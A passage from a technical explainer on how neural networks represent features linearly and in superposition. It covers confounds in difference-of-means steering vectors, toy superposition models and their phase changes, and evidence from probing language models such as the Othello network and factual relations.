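If feature 3 also switches on in half of the pairs, the mean difference becomes *w*₁ + ½*w*₃ = (0.75, −0.43), which points 30 degrees away from *w*₁. If feature 3 switches on in every pair, the difference is (0.5, −0.87), which is 60 degrees away. That vector is also −*w*₂, so nobody could tell from it whether features 1 and 3 had switched on or feature 2 had switched off.

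*w*₁ can be a poor readout direction even when we know it exactly. The first row of the table gives each direction's inner product with the activation vector when only feature 2 is active. The second row gives the inner products after steering by adding *w*₁.

| Activation vector | Reading along *w*₁ | Reading along *w*₂ | Reading along *w*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only feature 2 active | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
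| The same, plus *w*₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

Feature 1 is absent from the first input, but its reading is −0.5 instead of 0. Adding *w*₁ raises the reading for feature 1 by 1, as intended, and lowers each of the others by 0.5. A different linear readout would not help. The three directions sum to zero, so any readout direction that gives 0 for features 2 and 3 also gives 0 for feature 1.

An input on which features 1 and 2 were both active would produce the same activation vector without steering, and so the same distorted readings. These side effects are therefore the normal interference between the two features, and do not mean that the estimate is wrong.

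### Random mismatches

Real pairs rarely differ in only one feature. Suppose 100 other features also change in each pair, each by one unit up or down at random, along directions nearly orthogonal to *w*ᵢ and to one another. In a single pair, these changes sum to a vector of length about √100 = 10, while *w*ᵢ has length 1. Averaging over *N* pairs leaves *w*ᵢ unchanged and shrinks the sum of the other changes to about 10/√*N*, so the cosine between the mean difference and *w*ᵢ is about 1/√(1 + 100/*N*).

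| Pairs averaged | Length of the random part | Length of the mean difference | Cosine with *w*ᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10.05 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1.005 | 0.995 |

The mean difference gets shorter as it gets more accurate. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that with more pairs, the raw difference between positive and negative examples shrank while steering with it improved. A researcher who preferred the pairs with the largest differences might therefore be choosing poorly matched pairs.

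A few hundred pairs are often enough for a stable average. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) computed difference vectors in Meta's Llama 2-7B-Chat for 36 datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality, and compared vectors from small random subsets with the vector from a full set of 500 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. Drawing the subsets from the same 500 pairs inflates the agreement a little. If all the mismatch were random, a cosine of 0.90 at 100 pairs would imply a cosine of about 0.87 with the vector from unlimited pairs.

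Braun also found that the differences from individual pairs pointed in nearly the same direction for some datasets and scattered widely for others. Scatter may mean that the feature lacks a consistent direction, but it does not prove it. In the calculation above, every pair's difference contains the same *w*ᵢ but has a cosine of only about 0.10 with it.

Another way to measure random error is to split the data in two and compute a vector from each half. *From Stories to Features* (2026) did this for 1,036 concepts, and each half had 500 stories on each side of the contrast. In all three models tested, the distance from each concept's vector to its nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the vector's estimated error.

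Two random halves of a dataset have the same confounds, however, so the directions estimated from them can be very similar and still be wrong. Choosing halves that don't share the suspected confound is more informative. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) did this for emotion directions in a speech model, using recordings of ten speakers. When the directions came from different speakers, roughly a third of the similarity between emotions disappeared, because it had come from the shared voices. The remaining similarity was still hard to interpret, because the anger direction from some speakers had a cosine of 0.65 with the anger direction from others and 0.60 with their surprise direction.

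### Confounds and unmatched groups

Often researchers have no matched pairs, only two groups of texts, such as one in French and one in English. They then subtract one group's mean activation vector from the other's. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) points out that the average of the pair differences equals the difference between the two means, so the arithmetic is the same in both cases. But matching changes which features differ between the two sides.

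For two groups defined by whether feature *i* is present, the sum formula gives

mean(*h* | *x*ᵢ = 1) − mean(*h* | *x*ᵢ = 0) = *w*ᵢ + Σ *b*ⱼ*w*ⱼ, where the sum runs over all features *j* other than *i*, and

*b*ⱼ = mean(*x*ⱼ | *x*ᵢ = 1) − mean(*x*ⱼ | *x*ᵢ = 0)

The vertical bar stands for "among inputs where". The sum is the bias, and *b*ⱼ is the imbalance in feature *j* between the groups. If 70% of the French texts are about men and 50% of the English ones are, the difference vector contains the direction for French plus 0.2 times the direction for "is about a man". In the plane example, if feature 3 were active on three quarters of one group and one quarter of the other, its imbalance would be ½ and it would cause the same 30-degree error as before.

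Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) derives it for studies that compare a treated group with a control group. The error in the estimated effect depends on how much the average of the omitted variable differs between the groups after adjustment for the recorded variables.

Small imbalances across many features add up. If 100 features with nearly orthogonal directions each have an imbalance of 0.1, the bias has length 1 and the cosine with *w*ᵢ is 0.71. Going from 100 pairs to 10,000 would leave the cosine at 0.71, whereas it raised the cosine from 0.71 to 0.995 when the mismatches were random.

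Even when nothing is confounded, unmatched groups need more data than matched pairs. Suppose each text has about 100 other active features, drawn independently from many rare features with nearly orthogonal directions. Two groups of 100 texts will differ by chance in how often each feature occurs. These differences add up to a vector of length about 1.4, which lowers the cosine to 0.58. Pairs that hold the other features fixed would give a cosine of 1.

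#### Removing the imbalance

The bias vanishes if feature *i* varies independently of the other features. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) shows that the difference of means then recovers the feature's direction, whatever the shape of the remaining noise. This independence is needed only in the data used to estimate the direction. Even if a bird classifier was trained on pictures that show waterbirds only against water, a researcher can estimate the background's direction from a separate set that shows both waterbirds and landbirds against both water and land.

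Balancing can even remove a confound present in every pair. In an example from Schouten and Bloem, "Grass is green" and "Grass is not green" differ in truth and in the word "not". Subtracting the false sentence from the true one gives the truth direction minus the negation direction. For "Grass is not purple" and "Grass is purple", the true sentence is the negated one, so the same subtraction gives the truth direction plus the negation direction. Averaging over equal numbers of both kinds of pair cancels the negation direction.

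Researchers can miss this kind of confound when they group examples by outcome. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines vectors built by subtracting a model's failures from its successes on questions with two possible labels, "entailment" and "contradiction". If most failures involve one label, the groups differ in both label and success, and the vector mainly captures a preference for a label. The paper's proposed remedies include balancing both groups by label and swapping the labels in the template.

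Regression is an alternative to balancing when the confounding features have been recorded. It predicts the activations from all the recorded features at once and gives each feature its own vector. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) recommends regression in general, but found that simple averages worked well on a task about names in sentences because the chosen attributes were statistically independent. Neither balancing nor regression corrects for unrecorded features. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) warns that imbalances such as those in topic, style or length can remain even in deliberately balanced data.

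Matching is laborious for the same reason. Wang and colleagues note that length, syntax, shared words, answer format and task framing often differ between positive and negative prompts. They tried to control for these differences by having a model guess words from clues. The clues for "bank" might be "money, finance, teller, account" and those for "treasury" "money, finance, bonds, reserve", so that the shared subject of finance cancels. They discarded pairs whose clue lists differed in length by more than two tokens or that failed other checks, and kept about 130 of every 500 candidates.

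#### Choosing what to subtract

A perfectly matched pair can still differ in two features if one replaces the other. For example, the clue lists above give a vector from "treasury" to "bank", which contains the "bank" direction minus the "treasury" direction. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) makes the same distinction for sentiment, between subtracting negative text from positive text and subtracting text with no sentiment from positive text.

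The two comparisons give the same direction if sentiment is a single feature that runs from negative to positive, but different directions if a model has separate features for positive and negative sentiment. With *w*₁ for positive and *w*₂ for negative sentiment in the plane example, the comparison with neutral text gives *w*₁, which is correct for the change from neutral to positive. The comparison with negative text gives *w*₁ − *w*₂ = (1.5, −0.87), which is 30 degrees from *w*₁ and is correct for the change from negative to positive.

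### Conditions for recovering a direction

*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) puts the central result cautiously: when two inputs differ in one concept, the difference between their representations "may align" with that concept's direction. Some caution is sensible with a trained model, because exact recovery of *w*ᵢ from an average of pair differences requires all of the following:

- The activation vector is a sum of separate contributions from the features.
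- Feature *i* has the same direction in every context that the pairs come from. The size of its change may vary, as long as the changes do not average to zero.
- The activations come from a point in the network where the sum holds, such as before a normalisation layer rescales it.
- No other feature changes systematically between the two sides, either by accident or as a consequence of changing feature *i*.
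- There are enough pairs for random changes to average out.

Orthogonal directions are not on the list, and neither is sparsity.

#### Additivity

Features might interact. Suppose the layer adds an extra vector *u* whenever features *i* and *j* are both active. Subtracting a pair that differs in feature *i* then gives *w*ᵢ + *u* if feature *j* is active in both inputs, and *w*ᵢ if it is active in neither. If feature *j* is present in 30% of the pairs, the average is *w*ᵢ + 0.3*u*. This is a legitimate average effect, but it depends on how often feature *j* appears in the chosen pairs.

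Four inputs are enough to test whether two features interact. If language and gender contribute separately, "roi" minus "king" should equal "reine" minus "queen", and any discrepancy is the interaction. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) applies this idea to words, separating what all uses of "walk" share, what all verbs share, and what is specific to "walk" as a verb. It checks the measurement on artificial languages in which the strength of each part is known.

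Trained models can look far from additive at first. *The Illusion of Control* (2026) fitted an additive model to an encoder's vectors for texts labelled with four attributes, such as sentiment and cuisine. The fit explained only 31.7% of the variance with GPT-2, 38.3% with GPT-2-Medium and 47.6% with LLaMA-3.2 1B.

These low percentages are weaker evidence against additivity than they seem. In GPT-2-Medium, the standard deviation per dimension averaged 0.43 among texts with identical labels and 0.33 among the means for different label combinations. Squaring these figures suggests that differences between combinations account for only about 37% of the variance, roughly the most that any model based on the labels could explain. The additive model explained about that much. Much of the remaining variance probably comes from features outside the four labels, and the paper reports that adding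 an interaction term did not help.

#### The same direction in every context

Schouten and Bloem allow each pair to have its own step size along a common direction. The average difference then points in the right direction, and its length is the average step size. But if the step is *w*ᵢ in half of the contexts and −*w*ᵢ in the other half, the average is zero. The direction can also rotate, as it does for features arranged in a circle, such as the days of the week, where the step from one value to the next points in a different direction at each place on the circle.

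*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent a statement as factual at the start of a long conversation and as non-factual by the end, or vice versa. The change affects information relevant to the conversation but mostly not generic facts.

A constant direction could still explain this reversal. The model might keep one direction for "true in this conversation" and change which statements it represents as true, making the researcher's labels out of date. But the paper also found that steering along one direction had very different effects at different points in a conversation, which is harder to explain by outdated labels alone. In either case, averaging pairs from the beginnings and ends of conversations could weaken or cancel a direction that is clear in each group.

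#### Normalisation layers

Transformers usually rescale an activation vector before passing it to an attention layer. A common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its length, apart from constant factors. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (Menary, Kaski and Freitas, 2024) points out that every feature affects this length, so each feature's contribution after rescaling depends on all the others.

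If the vectors are normalised before subtraction, their difference still contains part of the context. Suppose the context contributes (0, 1) and feature *i* adds (1, 0). Without normalisation, the difference is (1, 0). Dividing each vector by its length turns (1, 1) into (0.71, 0.71) and leaves (0, 1) unchanged, so the difference becomes (0.71, −0.29), which is 22.5 degrees from the feature's direction. With a context ten times as long, the error is only 2.9 degrees. Over many pairs, errors from unrelated contexts largely cancel, but a component common to all contexts leaves a bias.

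Menary and colleagues prove that the interference disappears only if the separate parts of the representation are orthogonal and each has a constant length. Under superposition, the features cannot all be strictly orthogonal. The interference may still be modest in practice, since in models trained to add numbers, Menary and colleagues bounded how much the lengths vary at about ±20% for 90% of vectors.

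Taking activations from the residual stream before normalisation avoids the error at that point. The step may still vary with context, because earlier layers took normalised inputs, which may have changed how much they added for a feature.

#### Changes that entail other changes

Sometimes a researcher cannot change one feature without changing another. Turning "The king said he was tired" into a sentence about a queen also turns "he" into "she". If the model has one feature for the person's gender and another for the pronoun, the difference vector is the sum of their directions. More pairs of the same kind give a more precise estimate of the sum but do not separate the two directions.

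*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) explains that two concepts that always change together cannot be told apart. Its proof therefore requires sufficiently varied pairs, including pairs in which one concept changes without the other. For example, "The king was tired" and "The queen was tired" differ in the noun but contain no pronoun. If the activations are additive and the two features change by the same amounts as before, subtracting this pair's difference from the earlier one leaves the pronoun's direction.

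Taking differences also makes this problem smaller than separating all the features in a layer, because features that never change within a pair drop out and only the rest have to be distinguished. In the plane example, one activation vector does not determine the values of all three features. But if feature 2 never changes within a pair and *w*₁ and *w*₃ are known, every difference splits in exactly one way into a multiple of *w*₁ and a multiple of *w*₃.

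Separating a real difference vector into its components gives less clean results. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) studied a vector from PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, in the language model Qwen2.5-7B. A language model used to judge the vector's effects listed many unrelated topics. Splitting the vector into several basis vectors gave more consistent effects, but some of the basis vectors were also mixtures. One mostly framed text in terms of research findings, but the concepts listed for it also included "capitalization emphasis" and "RNN training with multiple GPUs".

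## Small trained networks whose features are known

In a small network trained on artificial data, the experimenter chooses the features and can find each one's representation direction in the trained weights. The experimenter can then compare estimated directions with the true ones, which nobody can do in a language model because nobody has a list of its features. These toy models also help answer whether ordinary training produces overlapping directions, which the proofs leave open.

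### Compressing a list of features

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to squeeze the values of *n* features into *d* numbers, with *d* smaller than *n*, and then rebuild the original values. In their artificial data, each feature is 0 with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Given a list *x* of all *n* values, the network computes

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

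The columns of *W* are the representation directions *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, so *h* is exactly the weighted sum that the linear representation hypothesis describes. Multiplying by *W*ᵀ takes the inner product of *h* with each of the same directions, so every feature's representation direction is also its readout direction. The bias *b* adds a constant to each reading. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to minimise the average of

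Σ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′)²

where the importance *I*ᵢ determines how much an error in feature *i* costs. After training, the length of *w*ᵢ is near 0 if the network has dropped the feature and around 1 if it represents it.

The first experiment had 20 features and 5 dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was active on every input, the network gave each of the five most important features its own dimension and dropped the other 15. As sparsity rose, the network represented more features by letting their directions overlap. The less important features overlapped first, and the overlap gradually spread to the most important ones. At first, pairs of features shared a dimension by pointing in exactly opposite directions, and at higher sparsity features formed other shapes. A larger network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly. Researchers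 at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced these basic results.

Sharing also requires fewer dimensions than features. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the experiment and found no sharing at any sparsity when the network had as many dimensions as features. With twice as many features as dimensions, 74% of features shared dimensions at a sparsity of only 0.3. With four or eight times as many, the change to sharing came at a higher sparsity, around 0.6.

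### Why a linear network never shares

Without the ReLU, the same network represents only the five most important features, however sparse the data. Two features in one dimension are enough to show why. Let their weights be *a* and *c*, so that *h* = *ax*₁ + *cx*₂. Suppose the features are uncorrelated, have the same variance, and the bias corrects for their averages. The reading of the first feature is then *a*²*x*₁ + *acx*₂, where the second term is interference. Adding up the errors for both features and dividing by the variance gives

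*I*₁ + *I*₂ − (2 − *s*)(*I*₁*a*² + *I*₂*c*²), where *s* = *a*² + *c*²

For any fixed *s*, this error is lowest when all the weight is on the more important feature. The best value of *s* is then 1, and the remaining error equals the importance of the dropped feature. If the features are equally important, splitting the weight between them does just as well. Sparsity changes only the variance, which multiplies every arrangement's error by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which arrangement is best.

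The ReLU breaks this tie because, as in the earlier one-dimensional example, it limits an opposite pair's errors to inputs on which both features are active. Elhage and colleagues split the loss by the number of active features and pointed out that, as sparsity approaches 1, almost all inputs with any active features have just one. On those inputs, negative interference adds nothing to the loss. A slightly negative bias can also remove small positive readings, and the network compensates for the weaker signal by lengthening the representation directions.

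### When sharing pays

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension to map where the features begin to share it. They fixed the importance of the first feature at 1, varied the importance of the second from 0.1 to 10, and varied the sparsity of both. The resulting phase diagram has separate regions where the second feature is absent, has the dimension to itself, or shares it with the first.

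The boundaries follow roughly from comparing these three arrangements. If each feature is active on a fraction *p* = 1 − *S* of inputs, dropping a feature of importance *I* and always guessing its average gives an expected loss of *I*(*p*/3 − *p*²/4), which is *I* times the feature's variance. An opposite pair makes errors on a fraction *p*² of inputs, where each reading is wrong by the smaller of the two values. The mean square of the smaller value is 1/6, so the pair's expected loss is (1 + *I*)*p*²/6 if the other feature has importance 1.

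Two equally important features should therefore share a dimension if each is active on less than 57% of inputs. If one is ten times as important as the other, they should share only if each is active on less than 16%, because even rare errors in the important feature outweigh the benefit of storing the unimportant one. At each threshold, a different arrangement begins to have the lower loss, so the best weights change abruptly. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with the freezing of water.

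In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, without biases, and found that some of the transitions are gradual rather than sharp. He also found another arrangement, which occurs when both features are important and often active. Both directions are then about +0.71, so one can tell from the activation that a feature is active but not which one. Redwood's replication found that the phase diagram looks quite different with other activation functions, so the thresholds are specific to this network.

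### Fractions of a dimension

With more dimensions, features can share in more complicated ways. To measure how much of a dimension each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues defined

*D*ᵢ = |*w*ᵢ|² / Σ (*ŵ*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ)², where the sum runs over all features *j*, including *i*

Here *ŵ*ᵢ is *w*ᵢ rescaled to length 1. A feature whose direction is orthogonal to all others has *D*ᵢ = 1. In an opposite pair of unit vectors, each feature has *D*ᵢ = 1/(1 + 1) = ½. For three unit vectors at 120 degrees, each pair has a dot product of −½, so each feature has *D*ᵢ = 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. Shi and colleagues note that the *D*ᵢ values add up to at most the number of dimensions.

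In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the shares clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a regular arrangement:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

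A 30-dimensional network can contain many of these small groups, each in a subspace orthogonal to the others, so a feature interferes only with the few others in its own group. Pairs of features pointing in opposite directions dominated over a wide range of sparsities. The shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem of how electrons confined to a sphere would spread out. They do so because, when features are equally important and rarely active together, minimising the loss amounts to spreading points over a sphere under an unusual repulsive force.

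Features form less regular shapes when they differ in sparsity. Five equally sparse features in two dimensions formed a regular pentagon. When the experimenters made one feature more frequent, the directions of the other features moved away from it, and when they made it rarer, the others moved closer. Once it was rare enough, the network stopped representing it and arranged the remaining four features as two opposite pairs.

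The geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" to Elhage and colleagues, so they suspected it was partly peculiar to their model. A related toy model with a different loss, studied by Scherlis and colleagues, provides some evidence for this. Shi and colleagues describe its features as forming one large overlapping group where the ReLU network would form several small ones.

The share can also be misleading when many features overlap. With 160 features in 20 dimensions and a sparsity of 0.99, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* measured a share of about 0.08 for every feature. A cutoff of 0.1 would have classified all of them as dropped, although their squared lengths averaged 1.40 and the network rebuilt its inputs well. That cutoff was too strict for this network, where the average share could be at most 20/160, or 0.125.

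### Neurons that compute with shared dimensions

The networks described so far store features without computing anything from them, and their hidden layer has no ReLU, so its axes are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer to output the absolute value of each feature, with the features now ranging from −1 to 1. An exact solution uses two neurons per feature, because |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

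With 100 features and 40 neurons, each neuron handled a single feature when the features were dense. As sparsity rose, neurons began to handle several features, and the network computed approximate absolute values for more features than it had neurons. Single-feature and shared neurons often coexisted, and the most important features tended to have dedicated neurons. Many shared neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others, so their strongest activations almost always came from a single feature. A researcher who looked only at those activations could easily mistake a shared neuron for a single-feature one.

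Some networks handled interference by making it asymmetric. One neuron had input weights of 2 and −½ for two features, and output weights of ½ and 2. As a result, the first feature interfered strongly with the second, which barely interfered with the first. Whenever the strong interference would occur, another neuron subtracted a large amount from the second feature's output, making it negative, and the final ReLU set it to zero.

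### Interference that helps

The polygons and opposite pairs arise when features occur independently. Elhage and colleagues also tested features that always become active together. When the network had enough room, it represented them in orthogonal directions. With less room, it represented them in directions that were close together, and with even less room, it stored only their sum. Features that never occur together tended to get opposite directions. These tests used small, artificial groups of features, whereas features in real text are correlated in much more complex ways.

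Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, kept the network but used words from real text as the features. They chose the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing words such as "the" and "of". Each input is a list of 10,000 zeros and ones that records which of these words occur in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The network was trained on about 1.6 million of these lists to compress each one and rebuild it. The features are still known exactly, but they have the correlations of real text.

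When features are correlated, interference from one can help reconstruct the other. Suppose "Christmas" and "December" always occur together and share one dimension, each with a weight of 0.71. When both are present, *h* is 1.41 and each word's reading is 1.41 × 0.71 = 1, which is correct. Half of each reading comes from the word itself and half from interference by the other word. Opposite directions are best for rare independent features but would be worst here, because the two words would always cancel.

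The risk is that "December" alone would give a false positive, with a reading of 0.5 for "Christmas". A bias of −0.5 followed by a ReLU would remove the false positive, but "Christmas" alone would then go undetected too. The trained networks showed a milder version of this tradeoff. Given a list containing only "Christmas", the output for that word was about 0.2 instead of 1. In 81% of the validation texts containing "Christmas", interference from other words improved the output. Words related to the Beatles depended even more on context. The network barely detected them in isolation, but in real texts the *R*² for "Beatles" and the band members' surnames was above 0.5.

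Interference can therefore help a network as well as add noise it has to filter out. If correlated features have similar directions, the other active features can supply part of a feature's signal, and the ReLU only has to remove the remaining errors.

#### Narrow layers and weight decay

In a synthetic experiment, Prieto and colleagues arranged 12 features in a ring, like the months, so that neighbours were often active together and opposite features rarely were. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the ReLU network placed the features in a circle, as a linear network did. With 6 to 10 dimensions, it switched to pairing features that rarely occurred together and giving them opposite directions, and the ReLU removed the interference. With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own dimension and the circle disappeared.

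The circle is the linear solution, which uses the first few principal components of the data. If the features are so correlated that their values vary along only *d* directions, a linear network with *d* dimensions can reconstruct them all exactly. The earlier limit on linear readouts does not apply to such data because it was derived for features that vary independently.

Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of squared weights, also favours the linear solution. Filtering out interference requires a direction of length about 1 for each of the *n* features, so the squared weights sum to about *n*, compared with only *d* in the linear solution. In the "Christmas" and "December" example, the squared weights sum to 1 for the shared direction and would sum to 2 for two separate directions.

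The word networks followed the same pattern. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings had similar directions and formed clusters such as verbs, names and sports. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions but returned with weight decay. Researchers have reported similar clusters in language models, which developers usually train with weight decay.

Even words that the network represented poorly, with an *R*² below 0.3, clustered by meaning. The network placed them along directions shared with related words but had too little capacity to record which of those words was present.

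#### The circle of months

In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. The circle comes from how often the months occur together in the text. On Wikipedia, "January" occurs with "February" and "December" more often than with "August", and principal component analysis of the raw word lists gives the same circle without a network. No two month directions were orthogonal, yet a linear decoder recovered the months with an *R*² of 0.98.

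The circle here consists of twelve ordinary features with one direction each, although circles like it, which also occur in language models, seem to be evidence against the idea that each feature has a single direction. Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters and a circle of months in a small transformer trained to record which words had occurred so far.

Other circles and maps arise because the network needs them for its task, not as a by-product of compression. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to tell which way one American city lies from another, using data in which no pair of cities occurred together more often than any other pair. The cities' vectors still contained a map, from which a linear probe recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an *R*² of 0.98. Keeping only the two coordinate directions lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them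 lowered it to 22%. A circle in a language model could have either origin, and we cannot tell which from its shape alone.

Most words did not behave like the months. At 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words passed a test for linear recovery with a threshold of 0.5, and another 4,073 passed only with a nonlinear decoder. The remaining 5,400 or so presumably passed neither. A linear readout might still detect those 4,073 words, since a rare feature can have a poor *R*² and still be easy to detect.

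#### What correlation means for subtraction

In these networks *h* = *Wx* holds exactly, so subtracting the activations on two word lists that differ only in "Christmas" gives the exact direction for "Christmas". This remains true when words are correlated in the training data, but the correlations make the network learn a direction for "Christmas" that points partly towards "December".

If the difference vectors for "Christmas" and "December" are similar, it is hard to tell whether the pairs were badly matched or the network really represents the two words in similar directions. Comparing unmatched texts with and without "Christmas" would make the vectors look even more similar, since "December" is more common in texts that mention Christmas. Removing the overlap afterwards would distort the "Christmas" direction if the overlap is really part of it. It is safer to balance how often "December"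 appears in the two groups before computing the difference.

### From partial to full representation

Most of Elhage and colleagues' networks had at most a few hundred features. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the same model with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on an average input. In narrow networks, some features had directions of similar, substantial length and the rest had directions of almost zero length, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. Wider networks represented more features, and those with at least about 350 dimensions represented all of them.

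At every width, the network represented more features than it had dimensions, so there was superposition both before and after this transition. The transition changed whether the network left any features out.

The transition occurs where representing a feature becomes cheaper than dropping it. The cost of dropping a feature depends on its variance and not on the width. Representing it causes interference, which grows with the number of active features *k* and shrinks as the layer widens. Guo and colleagues calculate that the two costs balance at a width of order

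*k* log(*n*/*k*)

For *n* = 10,000 and *k* = 50, this gives 265 with natural logarithms, which is reasonably close to 350 given that the formula leaves out a constant factor. Compressed sensing gives the same expression for the number of measurements needed to recover a sparse list. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) proved a related result for features with values 0 and 1: a ReLU readout like this one can identify the active features with high probability when their expected number is at most of order *d*/log *n*. Their proof requires evenly spread directions with little overlap between any two.

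On the narrow side of the transition, most of the loss comes from dropped features, so it is roughly proportional to *k* and falls only slowly with width. On the wide side, the loss comes from interference and is inversely proportional to width, growing roughly with *k*².

Guo and colleagues also studied a version of the network that forced all directions to have the same length. The average squared overlap was as small as geometry allows. Training had reduced the loss further by skewing the interference so that large positive errors were rarer than large negative ones, which the ReLU removes. Trained directions are therefore better than random ones even with thousands of features.

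Real features are not equally common. When Guo and colleagues made some features more frequent than others, the more frequent ones gained directions first and received a larger share of the dimensions. The network needed more width to represent every feature, but its loss was lower. If the frequencies were too unequal, the lengths of the feature vectors varied continuously, and no clear line separated represented features from dropped ones. In their tests, the transition stayed sharp when frequency fell no faster than about 1/*i* for the *i*-th most common feature. English word frequencies fall at about that rate, so a language model might not have a sharp transition.

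### From toy models to language models

Superposition in these networks is a property of the weights and does not depend on how anyone interprets the activations. It arises during training, without being designed in, when features are sparse and outnumber the dimensions. Elhage and colleagues expected larger networks to show superposition and a mix of neurons that represent one feature and neurons that represent several, but they were much less sure about the polygons. Prieto and colleagues' results justify that caution, because realistic correlations between features replaced many of the regular shapes with clusters and circles.

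The toy models can't be used to determine how much superposition a language model has, because that depends on how many features the model has and how many are active at once, and nobody knows either number. Suppose a model has a million features and 4,096 dimensions. With 100 features active at once, Guo and colleagues' formula gives a critical width of about 900, so the model would have room for all million features. With 1,000 active, it gives about 6,900, and the model would probably drop many. The measures of sharing are also hard to apply to language models, because they require the directions of all the features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) points out that Elhage and colleagues never intended their count of dimensions per feature as a general measure of superposition.

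A toy network is also trained to reconstruct every feature, while a language model is trained to predict the next token and can discard features that don't help. Two features that matter equally to a human reader may therefore differ greatly in how much they improve the model's predictions.

Guo and colleagues suggest working backwards from the loss to estimate the number of features in natural language. Liu and colleagues had earlier found that the loss of openly available language models falls roughly in inverse proportion to their width, as it does in toy networks that represent every feature. But this match is indirect evidence, and Shi and colleagues consider the mechanism behind it unproven.

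## Evidence for linear and shared features in trained models

Evidence about features is less direct in trained language models than in toy networks. The evidence that features are linear is fairly strong, although it varies a great deal with the feature, the layer and the test. The evidence that models represent more features than they have dimensions is weaker, partly because the main method for finding those features scores almost as well when its directions are kept close to random vectors.

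### Choosing the right feature

The GloVe word embeddings solved most analogies in one test but fewer than a third in a broader one, so a good score on one set of word relations is weak evidence of a good score on others. A relation can also fail the analogy test even if a linear readout would detect it easily, because adding the difference between "king" and "man" to "woman" must give a vector closer to "queen" than to any other candidate.

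Whether a feature looks linear can depend on how it is defined. One example is a network that learns to predict the next move in the board game Othello from the list of moves so far. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues looked for the state of the board in its activations. As Lee and colleagues report, linear probes that classified pieces as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, reached 99% accuracy at the fourth of seven layers. Probes that classified pieces as black or white reached only 62–75%, which on its own would look like evidence for a non-linear representation.

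Given whose turn it is, the labels "mine" and "yours" can be converted to "black" and "white" by multiplication. Let *m* be 1 for a piece that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's piece, and let *t* be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A piece is black when *mt* = 1. If the network stores *m* along a direction *w*, replacing a white piece with a black one changes the activations by 2*w* on Black's turns and by −2*w* on White's, so the average change over equal numbers of both is zero. Replacing a "yours" piece with a "mine" piece changes the activations by 2*w* on every turn.

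A failed search for a direction is therefore weak evidence of non-linearity, since the researcher may have tested the wrong feature.

### Linear relations and how often facts occur

Some factual relations are much more linear than others, and Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, connected this to the training data. They used a method by Hernandez and colleagues that takes the vector *s* for a subject, such as "Miles Davis", from a middle layer, and the final vector *o* from which the model predicts the object, "trumpet". The layers in between are non-linear, but the method approximates them by

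*o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*

with a single matrix *W* and vector *b* for the whole relation "plays the instrument". It estimates both from eight examples, by measuring how small changes in *s* affect *o*. To test the result, one uses it to edit the subject's vector so that the model names a different object, such as "guitar". The proportion of successful edits is the relation's causality score.

Across 24 relations, this score correlated at 0.82 with how often subject and object had appeared together in training. It correlated less with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Average scores exceeded 0.9 once subject and object had co-occurred about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. The OLMo developers released versions of their models saved during training, and in these, relations that passed the threshold early were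 usually linear early. Merullo and colleagues could also use the linearity scores and the model's output probabilities to predict how often an object appeared in the training data, to within a factor of ten about 70% of the time.

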